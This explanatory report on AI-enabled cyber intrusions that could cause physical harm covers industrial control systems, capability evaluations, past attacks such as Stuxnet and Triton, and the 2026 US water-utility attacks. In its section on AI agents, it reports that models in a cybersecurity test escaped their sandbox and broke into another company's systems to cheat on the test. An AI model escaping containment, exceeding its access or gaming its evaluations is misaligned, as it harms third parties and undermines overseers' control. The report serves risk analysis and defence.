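# Compound threat models: AI-enabled cyber intrusion that leads to physical or biological harm

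## What a compound threat model is

In computer security, a threat model describes who might attack a system, by what route and with what result. Most threat models cover a single field. A compound threat model describes how harm could arise from an attack whose stages fall in different fields, such as a computer intrusion followed by physical damage. Because the attack moves from computers into an industrial plant, a hospital or a laboratory, different specialists understand different parts of it and few people understand the whole. AI matters here because models can now do much of the computer work in an attack, although the physical part still depends on equipment, materials and knowledge of a particular site.

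### The parts of the model

A compound threat model identifies an actor, which may be a criminal group, a state, an employee with a grievance, or in some cases an AI system that nobody told to attack. It then describes entry, the actor's first access to a computer, and movement from there to the target system, which is often a different machine on a different network. The next part is the effect on equipment or biology, and the last is harm to people. The model needs a separate argument for harm because many physical effects hurt nobody.

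The ordered stages form an attack chain, in which each stage depends on the one before. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, divides attacks similarly, into entry point, propagation path, coupling interface, physical consequence, and stealth or persistence. The coupling interface is where a wrong value in software becomes a physical movement. It deserves separate attention because a fault that is harmless in one layer of a system can cause harm when the next layer acts on it.

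*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual sequence for the computer part of the chain: attackers identify a target and its weaknesses, develop and deploy a means of attack, and keep their access long enough to steal data or destroy systems. Industrial targets need a longer sequence. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) adds a second stage to a model that analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin wrote for office networks. In the first stage, which resembles espionage, the intruder gains access, keeps it and learns about the target. In the second, the attacker uses that knowledge to develop an attack for one specific plant and tests it on similar equipment before carrying it out. A long time can pass between the two stages. Attackers can skip the first stage if the owner has connected industrial equipment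 directly to the internet.

### A water works

A town's water works has two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles office work, such as customers' bills and staff email. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. OT's tasks at a water works include monitoring tank levels, switching pumps, adding chemicals and adjusting pressure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to the US Congress from its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

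Most of this happens in control loops, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures something, such as the level in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to a pump or valve. Then the sensor measures again. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches machines on and off. Human operators follow the process on screens and change the set points as needed. The full system that runs an industrial process is called an industrial control system (ICS), a type of OT.

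IT and OT also differ in their priorities and upkeep. NIST puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first for IT, and human safety first for OT, followed by protection of the process. A plant that runs day and night often cannot restart a faulty server as an office can, and its owner may have to plan an outage weeks ahead, so software updates arrive late. OT equipment commonly stays in use for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT equipment.

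For a long time the two were mostly separate. Utilities then linked them, partly so that staff could run pumps and treatment remotely across a large area. Hinchman told Congress that these links have made it easier for online attackers to reach the operational side. The United States has more than 153,000 drinking water systems, and many have old equipment and little money for security.

### Why control of a computer is not control of the plant

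If an intruder reaches a controller at the waterworks, what happens next depends partly on physics. A pump can move only so much water, and a large tank takes time to fill or empty, which gives someone a chance to notice.

Plants also contain parts that no intruder can reach through a network. NIST lists gauges that work without software, hand-operated valves and breakers, and mechanical devices such as a relief valve, which opens by itself when pressure gets too high. Hazardous processes may also have a safety system, which is separate equipment that brings the plant to a safe state when the process leaves its limits. The best-known type has its own sensors and logic, and is common in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities. A water works may have no such system. The separation is also not always complete. Some newer safety systems exchange data with the control system, and Assante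 and Lee warned in 2015 that putting both on one network makes an attack much easier.

Operators who distrust the automation can switch it off and run the plant by hand. Water utilities in California, New Jersey and Nevada did so temporarily after ransomware (malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays) disrupted their computers, according to Hinchman. But someone may have to drive to a remote site, people react more slowly than machines, and operators can misjudge the state of the plant if their screens show false figures.

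Assante and Lee emphasize process knowledge, the understanding of how a particular plant works physically, because an attacker who wants a predictable and serious effect has to know the process, the engineering decisions behind it and the design of its safety equipment. Interrupting the control system is far easier. They also point out that an intruder without this knowledge may cause a physical effect by accident, since merely probing an industrial network can interrupt communications that the plant needs.

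Their paper is from 2015, when gaining process knowledge meant stealing documents, studying them and often buying equipment to practise on. How much AI models now shorten that work is one of the main factors in estimates of the danger.

### Disruption, damage and injury

Writers on this subject use "physical impact" and "cyber-physical attack" for very different results. Disruption means a service or process stops, slows or loses its automation without damage to equipment. Damage is physical harm to equipment, products, laboratory samples or the environment. Injury is harm to people, including illness and death.

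NIST suggests a table for plant owners that grades outages and casualties separately. An outage at several sites is high impact if recovery takes a day or more. For people on the site, a death is high impact, and a major injury or a lost workday is moderate. An incident can therefore get the top grade for outage and none for casualties. The table has no separate line for equipment damage, which would show up mainly as cost. This may be one reason accounts of incidents are often vague about such damage.

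Attacks do not always progress from disruption to damage to injury. A safety system that shuts down a plant causes disruption to prevent injury. A water outage that damages nothing can still hurt people some distance away, because hospitals need water to care for patients. Showing that it did hurt them requires evidence about the patients, not just a record of the outage.

### How developers test AI models for danger

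A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help with, something that could cause severe harm. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive test result is not always worrying.

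Musheno pictures the pathway as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents difficulty, not severity. The rungs are the actor's expertise, money, materials, access and staff. A state laboratory starts with most of its rungs in place and a novice with hardly any, so the same AI model can greatly help one and barely help the other. On this view, a good evaluation specifies the harm, the actor, the obstacle that the model removes and the physical obstacles that remain.

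Uplift is how much using AI improves a person's performance. To measure it, researchers give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with, for example, only an internet search, and compare the results. Because real weapons work would be dangerous and often illegal, the task is usually a harmless substitute that calls for similar skills.

The same experimental result can give different uplift figures, depending on how researchers express it. Suppose that 20 of 100 people succeed without AI and 35 of 100 succeed with it. The success rate rises by 15 percentage points, to 1.75 times what it was without AI. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) slightly more than double, from 0.25 to about 0.54.

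A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that set its biological threshold at a model that could enable "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon. The same developer had a different threshold for cyberattacks, with different tests.

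It is normal to treat advanced cyber threats separately from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts them in separate domains, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). Tests within each domain are also narrow. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues found that most cyber evaluations examine isolated skills instead of a full attack, and that biological evaluations generally assess single tools instead of a whole workflow.

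### Adviser, toolmaker and agent

AI can take part in an attack as an adviser, answering questions for a person who does the work, or as a toolmaker, writing code that a person then uses. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that until 2025, documented misuse of language models was mostly of these two kinds: more convincing deceptive emails, faster writing of malicious software, translation, and research on targets.

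In the remaining role, the model is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Much real use falls between the toolmaker and agent roles. In November 2025, a developer reported an intrusion in which its models did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in only for critical decisions.

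The International AI Safety Report stated in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. That was no longer true by July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. People had set the models a task, but no one had told them to attack Hugging Face. As CSIS describes it, the incident included the entry and movement parts of a compound threat model, but the models did nothing to physical equipment.

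Uplift studies, which measure how well a person does with the model's help, suit a model acting as an adviser. A model acting as an agent has to be tested on a cyber range, an isolated simulated network where attacks can run safely, and ideally end to end, with each stage starting from what the last one achieved. Neither kind of test would capture an attack in which the model changes roles, for example by acting alone on the network and then advising a person about machinery.

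### The open question

Tests that measure cyber and biological capability separately might miss attacks that combine computer intrusion with physical or biological harm. Access is one of the rungs on Musheno's ladder, and an intrusion is a way of getting it, so a model could look harmless in a biological test that assumes an actor without such access. But if the physical obstacles are high enough, adding a strong cyber capability to a weak physical one changes little, and separate tests would be roughly accurate. *SoK* (2026), a review of advanced AI and critical infrastructure, includes among its research questions how capabilities from a field such as cybersecurity carry over to infrastructure.

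Past incidents are the best proof that a whole chain can succeed, but the best-known industrial cases (Stuxnet, the Ukrainian power cuts and Triton) date from before capable language models. The record of incidents is also incomplete. In May 2026, the United States was still developing national reporting rules for cyber incidents, and Hinchman said the full number of attacks on water systems was unknown. Even when an attack is well documented, it is rarely clear how much AI contributed.

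Laboratory tests can provide some of the evidence that incidents don't. At Idaho National Laboratory's *Controls Laboratory* in the US, teams stage attacks on working models of waste water, chemical, electrical and gas systems, and can trace an attack from the internet through office networks to the physical components. These tests can show that an effect is possible on representative equipment, but not how likely a real attacker is to know enough to produce it.

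Tests of AI agents and studies with human participants measure AI's contribution more directly, but usually for only part of a chain. A low score is weak reassurance, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on what a model could do, as Bengio and colleagues note in the Singapore Consensus. Written threat models can cover a complete chain, but they rely on experts' estimates for the stages that nobody has measured.

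## Stuxnet, the Ukrainian power cuts and Triton

Before generative AI, intruders were publicly known to have deliberately disturbed industrial machinery through its computers in only a few cases. The best documented are Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz; the attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid in 2015 and 2016; and Triton, software that intruders planted in the safety system of a Saudi refinery in 2017. These cases give a rough measure of the time, people and knowledge that a full attack chain required without help from language models.

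### Stuxnet

Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin very fast and break easily. Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial controllers, reconstructed the sabotage in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) from the malicious code, images of the plant's control room and information about Iran's equipment. He divides such an attack into three layers: ordinary computers, industrial controllers and physical equipment. Stuxnet spread through the computers, took over the controllers that ran the centrifuges, and then made the centrifuges run in ways that strained their rotors. It got into the plant on the laptops and memory sticks of contractors, who had legitimate access and weaker security than the plant.

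The campaign went on for years. Someone submitted an early version of the software to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, and a little-known Belarusian company found a newer version in 2010. Antivirus companies did not recognize the early version until 2013, when they had newer versions to compare it with.

According to Langner, developing Stuxnet took the resources of a state, mainly for intelligence, infiltration and testing. The attackers needed in-depth knowledge of the plant's design and operation, which they could not have gained just by studying its network. They must also have practised on a working group of the same centrifuges filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges react differently. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into disguising the sabotage as poor reliability. He attributes the operation to the United States, and notes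 that several high-ranking officials were eager to boast about it to David Sanger of *The New York Times*.

It is not certain how much physical damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, which implies that they had broken. Iran's centrifuges often broke, but this was more than the analysts expected, and they thought Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner points out that there is no public information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's troubles in 2009 could in theory have had a different cause.

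Iran could replace the centrifuges it lost, since in the summer of 2010 it had about 4,000 running and another 5,000 in stock. The plant also had a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges so that the others could keep running, and the later version of Stuxnet did not target this system. Langner concludes that the attackers wanted to damage the plant gradually rather than destroy it. He estimates that they delayed the Iranian program by two years, and that destroying every running centrifuge at once would not have delayed it any longer.

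### The Ukrainian power cuts

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, attackers struck three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. The most detailed public account is SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS is a security training and research institute, and North American electricity companies use E-ISAC to share information about threats.

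The attackers had gained access more than six months earlier with deceptive emails to office staff. They stole passwords, moved from the office networks into the control networks and studied the control software, which was different at each of the three companies. On the day of the attack, they disconnected substations through the operators' own control software. They also disabled computers and communications equipment to slow the recovery, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not get through.

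SANS and E-ISAC stress that people caused the outage by operating the control systems directly, and that no malicious program caused it by itself. The analysts saw no sign of code that exploited a software flaw. In their view, the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance, more than their tools or expertise, because it let them learn the environment and hit several sites together. Nobody reported seeing any reconnaissance before the first break-in, so the analysts inferred it from how well coordinated the attack was. They also inferred that the attackers had tested their software on their own equipment.

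Michael Assante and Robert Lee, who wrote the two-stage model of industrial attacks, also co-wrote this analysis. Its finding that the Ukrainian attack followed the model completely is therefore not an independent test of the model.

The companies limited the harm by switching to manual operation and restored power within hours, but two months later they were still running their networks under constraints. The attackers damaged some communications devices at the substations beyond repair, though the analysts describe no damage to the power equipment. They rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected only a small share of the country's consumers. It was far smaller than the catastrophic blackouts that some threat models describe. The figures are rough, even though the case is well studied. The analysts count at least 27 disconnected substations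 across the three companies and suspect that the true number is higher, and one company alone reported 30.

Ukrainian officials blamed Russian security services for the attack. SANS and E-ISAC did not name a culprit but judged the attack consistent with a well-organized, well-funded group.

On December 17, 2016, attackers hit a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the capital lost power for about an hour. This time malicious software sent the switching commands, so nobody had to operate the controls. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment to cause physical damage, but failed because of mistakes in their own software. If he is right, this attack was more ambitious than the earlier one, even though the power cut was shorter.

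### Triton

The Triton intruders targeted refinery equipment that exists only to prevent accidents. US prosecutors did not name the refinery, but Hart Energy reported that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a complex on the Red Sea coast.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Triton Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017 and soon reached the computers that engineers used for the control and safety systems. On June 2 they accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped. Engineers from Schneider Electric, which made the safety system, blamed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after seven days. This gave the intruders two more months, and they used the time to test their software several times. On August 4 the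 software caused six safety controllers to shut the refinery down again, this time for ten days.

Neither shutdown caused physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which looks very low for ten idle days at a large refinery.

The intruders apparently intended much worse. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, from March 2022, summarizes an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at an institute affiliated with the Russian Ministry of Defense. Prosecutors allege that Gladkikh and others designed Triton to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Fortune (2022) reported that the refinery worked with sulfur, which brings a risk of explosion. But these are only accusations, and it is unclear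 how close the group came to causing an accident.

The safety system itself limited the harm. Its controllers compare the results from redundant processors, and when the intruders' software made those results differ, the controllers shut down the refinery. A plant that shuts down whenever its safety equipment is in doubt loses production, but it is also hard to harm through clumsy tampering with that equipment.

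Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* describes how the group customized the software for the exact model of safety controller the refinery used. Several weeks after the August shutdown, Gladkikh allegedly went back into the company's network to find out how the refinery had responded. Prosecutors say that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the company that owned them. CyberScoop reports that the US Treasury later sanctioned Gladkikh and the institute's director and deputy director. The sanctions suggest that American officials regard Triton as the work of an institution rather than one programmer.

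### Was process knowledge the scarce resource?

Assante and Lee argued that causing a predictable physical effect takes process knowledge. If they were right, there should be many intrusions and few physical effects, which roughly matches the record. Stuxnet reached about 100,000 computers worldwide, but its makers built it for the equipment of one plant, and there is no public record of damage anywhere else.

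The Justice Department's 2022 announcement also covers three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, whose group allegedly put malicious software on more than 17,000 devices between 2012 and 2014, including controllers at energy companies. In a later phase, the group got into the business network of the operator of a nuclear power plant in Kansas. Prosecutors described no physical effect from any of this.

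However, the FSB group may not have wanted a physical effect. Prosecutors said the group's access would have allowed the Russian government to disrupt these systems when it chose. Outside observers cannot tell whether a state is saving its access for a future conflict or does not know how to use it. The small number of physical effects relative to intrusions is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than it appears.

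The attacks also required very different amounts of process knowledge. Stuxnet required a great deal to wear out centrifuges slowly and in secret. Cutting off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 required much less, because the companies had already automated their substations and the control software was made for switching them. The attackers spent their time learning how three companies had arranged their systems, which they did through months of undetected access to the companies' networks.

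Triton suggests that realistic places to practise were also scarce, and they seem to have mattered about as much as knowledge. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that the group misunderstood how a refinery works. It failed because its software did not behave as intended on the safety controllers, a detailed engineering problem that falls between computer skill and process knowledge. Stuxnet's makers could find such mistakes on their test centrifuges. The Triton group made its June mistake in a working refinery, where the mistake stopped production and could have exposed the operation. The group may have had test equipment too, but if so, the equipment did not reproduce the refinery closely enough.

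Langner accepts that Stuxnet needed a state behind it but rejects the conclusion that all such attacks do. He argues that Stuxnet was expensive because its target was nearly unique and its makers insisted on secrecy. Power stations, substations and chemical plants mostly use standard products from a handful of suppliers, so a person who understands one plant can apply much of that knowledge to the next. Specialists can also turn what they know into software that less skilled people can use. An attacker who settles for cruder effects at many sites also does not need precision.

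The later cases give this argument mixed support. The attackers in Ukraine did carry out one plan across three companies with different control systems, and a year later software did part of the work that people had done by hand. But Langner thought sophisticated attacks were almost certain to follow Stuxnet, and the Ukrainian and Saudi attacks caused hours or days of disruption, with little lasting damage. They also did not come from the less capable attackers Langner had in mind. Governments have blamed a state for each attack, and a state provides money, patience and protection from arrest as well as knowledge. There are too few cases to tell which of these mattered most.

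The claim about process knowledge holds up best for attackers who wanted lasting or finely controlled damage. They found knowledge and realistic testing harder to obtain than access, whereas attackers who wanted a short power cut mainly needed long, undetected access. An AI model that can explain technical documents and write code for controllers might replace some of the specialists. It cannot supply centrifuges or a spare safety controller to practise on, although good simulations might partly make up for that.

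### Oldsmar, an attack that may not have happened

In February 2021 the sheriff of Pinellas County, Florida, announced that someone had broken into the computers of the water treatment plant in Oldsmar and tried to contaminate the water. Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (2021) refers to an "unlawful computer software intrusion". The plant uses lye to control the water's acidity, and an employee had reported that the lye setting had risen more than a hundredfold. The employee quickly changed it back.

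Even at the time, officials said the public had never been at risk. According to KPBS (2021), the city manager, Al Braithwaite, told reporters that the system had acidity alarms throughout and that the water would have taken more than a day to reach any customers.

Oldsmar nevertheless became a standard example in Washington. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that it came up at nearly every congressional hearing on cybersecurity. The director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA cited it in arguing for a $1 billion grant program, and an Environmental Protection Agency official mentioned it in March 2023 when announcing new rules for water utilities.

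That same month Braithwaite, who had since left the job, told a conference that there had been no attack. Braithwaite said the FBI had concluded after four months that the employee who reported the change had probably caused it by "banging on his keyboard". In April 2023 the FBI said only that its investigation could not confirm a deliberate computer intrusion as the cause, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). The FBI did not rule out an intrusion, so the headline of ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* goes further than the bureau did. The sheriff's office said its investigation was still open, and the city declined to discuss the matter. None of them appears to have published a fuller account since.

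WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, suggested early on that somebody might have meant to make a small change and accidentally left the zeros at the end of the old number.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Remote Access Attack on Oldsmar Water Treatment Facility 2021* (2022), which the US Department of Energy paid for, repeats the mistake, if it was one. It presents the event as an attack, with six techniques and 23 signs that staff might have noticed. The laboratory's analysts called the new level of lye lethal, although water experts had said in 2021 that it would not have killed any of the plant's 15,000 customers. The analysts worked from public reports, and nobody has updated the study since it came out in December 2022, four months before the FBI's statement. Incident counts based on such studies will include Oldsmar. The laboratory's study of Triton also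 rests on public reports, but in that case several companies examined the malicious software itself.

### Gaps in the record

Cyberattacks mistaken for equipment failures are probably harder to find than false alarms. If the Triton group had given up after June 2017, the first shutdown it caused might still count as a mechanical failure. Centrifuges at Natanz broke so often that extra breakages did not suggest sabotage. But plant owners also blame intruders too readily. The SANS team at first privately doubted Ukraine's claim that a cyberattack had caused the 2015 power cuts, because industrial companies often find malicious software on their networks and wrongly blame it for reliability problems.

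Secrecy makes it difficult to correct either kind of error. SANS and E-ISAC say it is extremely rare for victims to publish their internal records. The Ukrainian companies and government shared more than any earlier victim of a confirmed attack of this kind, but analysts still had no recordings of the attack's network traffic. Other victims have disclosed almost nothing. In 2014 Germany's federal office for information security reported that intruders had caused severe damage at a steelworks, but it did not name the plant, so outside experts could not check the account or learn much from it.

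The attacks on the steelworks, Natanz and Petro Rabigh, together with the two Ukrainian power cuts, make five attacks in about ten years. There are a few less well documented cases, but the total is still small compared with the roughly 30 countries that had offensive cyber programs by Langner's count in 2013. None of the published analyses of Natanz, Ukraine or Petro Rabigh describes an injury, so they document attack chains that reached physical equipment, but not the last step to human harm.

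These cases are also not a random sample. They became public because their effects were visible or their malware was unusual enough to interest foreign investigators. A cheap attack on a small plant attracts far less forensic work, so anyone judging by the public cases would probably overestimate the money and skill an attacker needs. The public cases also leave out groups that got into a plant's network, could not work out what to do there and left. Such failures would be the most direct evidence that a lack of process knowledge holds attackers back. Without knowing how many there were, nobody can calculate how often an intrusion leads to a physical effect.

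The age of these cases is another reason to be cautious about using them to estimate how often such attacks happen. In July 2026, a coordinated attack on water systems in several US states led some utilities to issue boil-water notices and switch to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*).

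## The 2026 attacks on water systems and industrial controllers

The intruders who attacked American water systems in July 2026 reached many utilities within days, and most of what they did there required no special knowledge of any one plant. The attacks had little in common with Stuxnet or Triton. Langner described a similar approach in 2013, arguing that an attacker who settles for crude effects can repeat them wherever owners use the same standard equipment. In August, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write code for industrial controllers. The agencies did not connect this activity to the July attacks, although some news reports treated the two as one story.

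### What the utilities lost

The first large group of victims was in Minnesota. *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026), by the security company Tenable, dates the attack there to July 26 and 27 and puts the number of affected communities at more than 30. Braham, Plymouth, South St. Paul and Maple Plain said publicly that they were affected. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents by July 30, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

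The intruders got into PLCs that were directly reachable from the internet and locked the operators out. Utilities could no longer see what the connected equipment was doing, and some could no longer control it. The consequences varied a good deal because some of the controllers only monitored equipment while others ran it, and some utilities could switch to manual operation more easily than others.

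Utilities told the FBI about flooding and loss of water pressure. The notice does not describe what flooded or how badly. Loss of pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so utilities commonly respond by telling customers to boil their water. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed in an alert on the same day that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". Neither agency said which utilities issued the boil-water notices, how many customers received them or how long staff had to run equipment by hand.

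There is no public evidence that anyone fell ill. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, a summary by the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that officials had no evidence of unsafe drinking water. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to supply or treatment as of August 4. The attacks therefore count as disruption, perhaps with some damage from the flooding. They still went further than the wave of intrusions into energy companies a decade earlier, which had no known physical effect.

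Altered instructions inside a controller are harder to notice than a lockout, which operators see at once. At least one organization told the FBI that it had found such alterations after staff saw discrepancies at several of its sites. US agencies had warned about this shortly before the July wave, in a July 22 advisory that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted. The advisory described earlier Iranian tampering that let systems become unsafe while operators saw normal displays. The Triton group allegedly wanted to do much the same at the Saudi refinery. However, the FBI has not said what the altered instructions in the July case would have done, or whether they did anything.

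The FBI suggested that the attacks spread so widely partly because outside contractors had set up similar networks for several of the victims, so an intruder who succeeded against one customer could repeat the attack on others. CISA added that operators, vendors and contractors sometimes install cellular modems without recording them in any inventory, so even a well-run utility may not know that its controllers are exposed. The intruders needed to understand a common way of connecting equipment, but could largely ignore how each town's pumps and tanks worked.

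### More than 100 systems

Estimates of the attacks' scale grew during August. On August 5, sources told CBS News that the attacks had reached at least a dozen states (*At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*, 2026). CISA published the first federal count in guidance on August 21, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026). The agency had seen malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems during July.

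eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) points out that CISA's count of more than 100 covers systems that attackers targeted, so it may include failed attempts and several systems at one utility. The count covers all of July, while the FBI's notice covers incidents from July 27 onward, and CISA did not claim that one attacker was behind all of them. The headline of SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) misstates the count as utilities. Minnesota's figure is smaller but more certain, because the state confirmed malicious activity at more than 30 community water systems.

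Even if each of CISA's 100 systems belonged to a different utility, the attackers would have targeted fewer than one in a thousand of the country's water systems. This suggests the national effect was limited, but it is little help in judging how hard the attacks were. That would require knowing how many exposed controllers the attackers tried and how many attempts failed, and nobody has published either number.

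### How strong is the case against Iran?

American officials suspected hackers backed by Iran, with which the United States was at war, and they had good reason to. In 2023 an Iranian-linked group broke into machines at a water facility in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and made them display anti-Israel messages (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026). The US government has said that the group, CyberAv3ngers, compromised at least 75 devices in that campaign. In April 2026 the FBI, CISA and other US agencies blamed Iranian-affiliated actors for a newer set of attacks on controllers in several industries, in an advisory that the Virginia Department of Health reproduced (*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

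But the April advisory came more than three months before the Minnesota attacks. The security company LevelBlue (2026) described the officially attributed campaign and the July wave as separate but closely related. Neither the FBI nor CISA named a culprit in their July 30 notices. A memo circulating among water utilities mentioned Iran but presented no direct evidence that it was responsible, according to *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The government had not publicly attributed the attacks as of August 27.

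President Trump rejected the suspicion and blamed Minnesota's "grossly incompetent" officials, in remarks that *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* (Schneier, 2026) quoted with some sarcasm. Trump gave no technical reason, and incompetence in Minnesota would not explain the incidents in other states. Robert Lee, who co-wrote the two-stage model of industrial attacks and now runs Dragos, raised a more serious objection. He thinks the culprit is probably Iran, but he told SecurityWeek that "probably isn't enough in geopolitics" (*Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days*, 2026). Other countries could stage attacks that look Iranian, and observers who already expect Iran are easy to fool.

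The main new evidence since August is a report that the security company Palo Alto Networks published on November 30. According to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026), the company's researchers found that CyberAv3ngers spent January 2025 to July 2026 preparing to reach controllers from several manufacturers. The group's targets included American water utilities and the British energy sector. The researchers did not report that any water became unsafe.

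This strengthens the case that the group had the means and the interest. It is weaker evidence about the late July attacks, because the activity the researchers could confirm from network data is older: one day of probing against 16 organizations in November 2025, and contact with the industrial networks of state governments and universities in March 2026. In December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) described the group as the hackers behind earlier attacks on US water utilities. The US government also attributes the 2023 attacks to the group. Iran remains the leading suspect in the July wave, but the public evidence does not establish who was responsible.

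### The advisory of August 19

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (advisory AA26-231A, 2026) reported that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA) issued the advisory jointly with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA. The most targeted sectors included manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals and food. The attackers were also targeting Siemens safety controllers, which recalls Triton, although the agencies did not make the comparison.

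The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying particular facilities and refining their code against particular types of controller so that they could disrupt operations later. This activity resembles the start of Assante and Lee's second stage, in which intruders develop and test an attack before carrying it out.

The advisory is somewhat unclear about how far the attackers had got. The agencies assessed that the attackers were reading information from controllers to prepare for future changes, but they also listed changes to data on the controllers, possibly made as tests, among the things the attackers were already doing. Such a change could be harmless or could disturb a running process, depending on what the data controls. The agencies did not report any such disturbance.

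The advisory was much more definite about AI, which it said was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working attack code for industrial systems. AI also helped attackers try different approaches and adapt to defences. The weaknesses were already known, and much of the information about them was public. AI turned that information into working code for people who might otherwise have needed a specialist programmer. Nothing in the advisory suggests that AI discovered new weaknesses or planned the operation.

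Five agencies with access to classified intelligence are a strong source, but they published no measurements. They did not estimate the hours saved, compare the attackers with others who had no AI, or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They also did not name the model, count the victims, or identify any plant where the code had caused a physical effect. The advisory's long list of possible consequences, including equipment damage and accidents, describes what unauthorized access to such controllers could lead to, not what had happened.

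Reporters soon linked the AI warning to the water attacks. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, wrote that the warning appeared to expand the campaign beyond water utilities. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) described the device in the warning as one that had played a key role in the water attacks. That is true of programmable logic controllers in general, but the FBI said on July 30 that it had seen the water attacks only on controllers made by Rockwell, which did not make the device in the AI warning. Neither the FBI's notice nor CISA's alert mentions AI.

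No official source has confirmed a connection between the July attacks and the controller attacks described in the August advisory. The same people could be responsible for both. The agencies said in August that attacks on controllers went beyond Siemens equipment, and water was one of the sectors they listed. Palo Alto Networks worked with Siemens on its November report, which also makes a connection plausible. Without confirmation, the July attacks are evidence that intruders can disrupt water supplies, and the August advisory is evidence that attackers use AI to write code for controllers. Neither source supports the claim that there was an AI-enabled attack on drinking water.

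### How much know-how attackers still need

Brian Proctor, who runs Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, thinks AI has already removed most of the obstacle. He told Greig that attackers now need time instead of expertise, and less and less of it. On this view, the reconnaissance in the August advisory is the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and "the second half is cheap once the first half is done."

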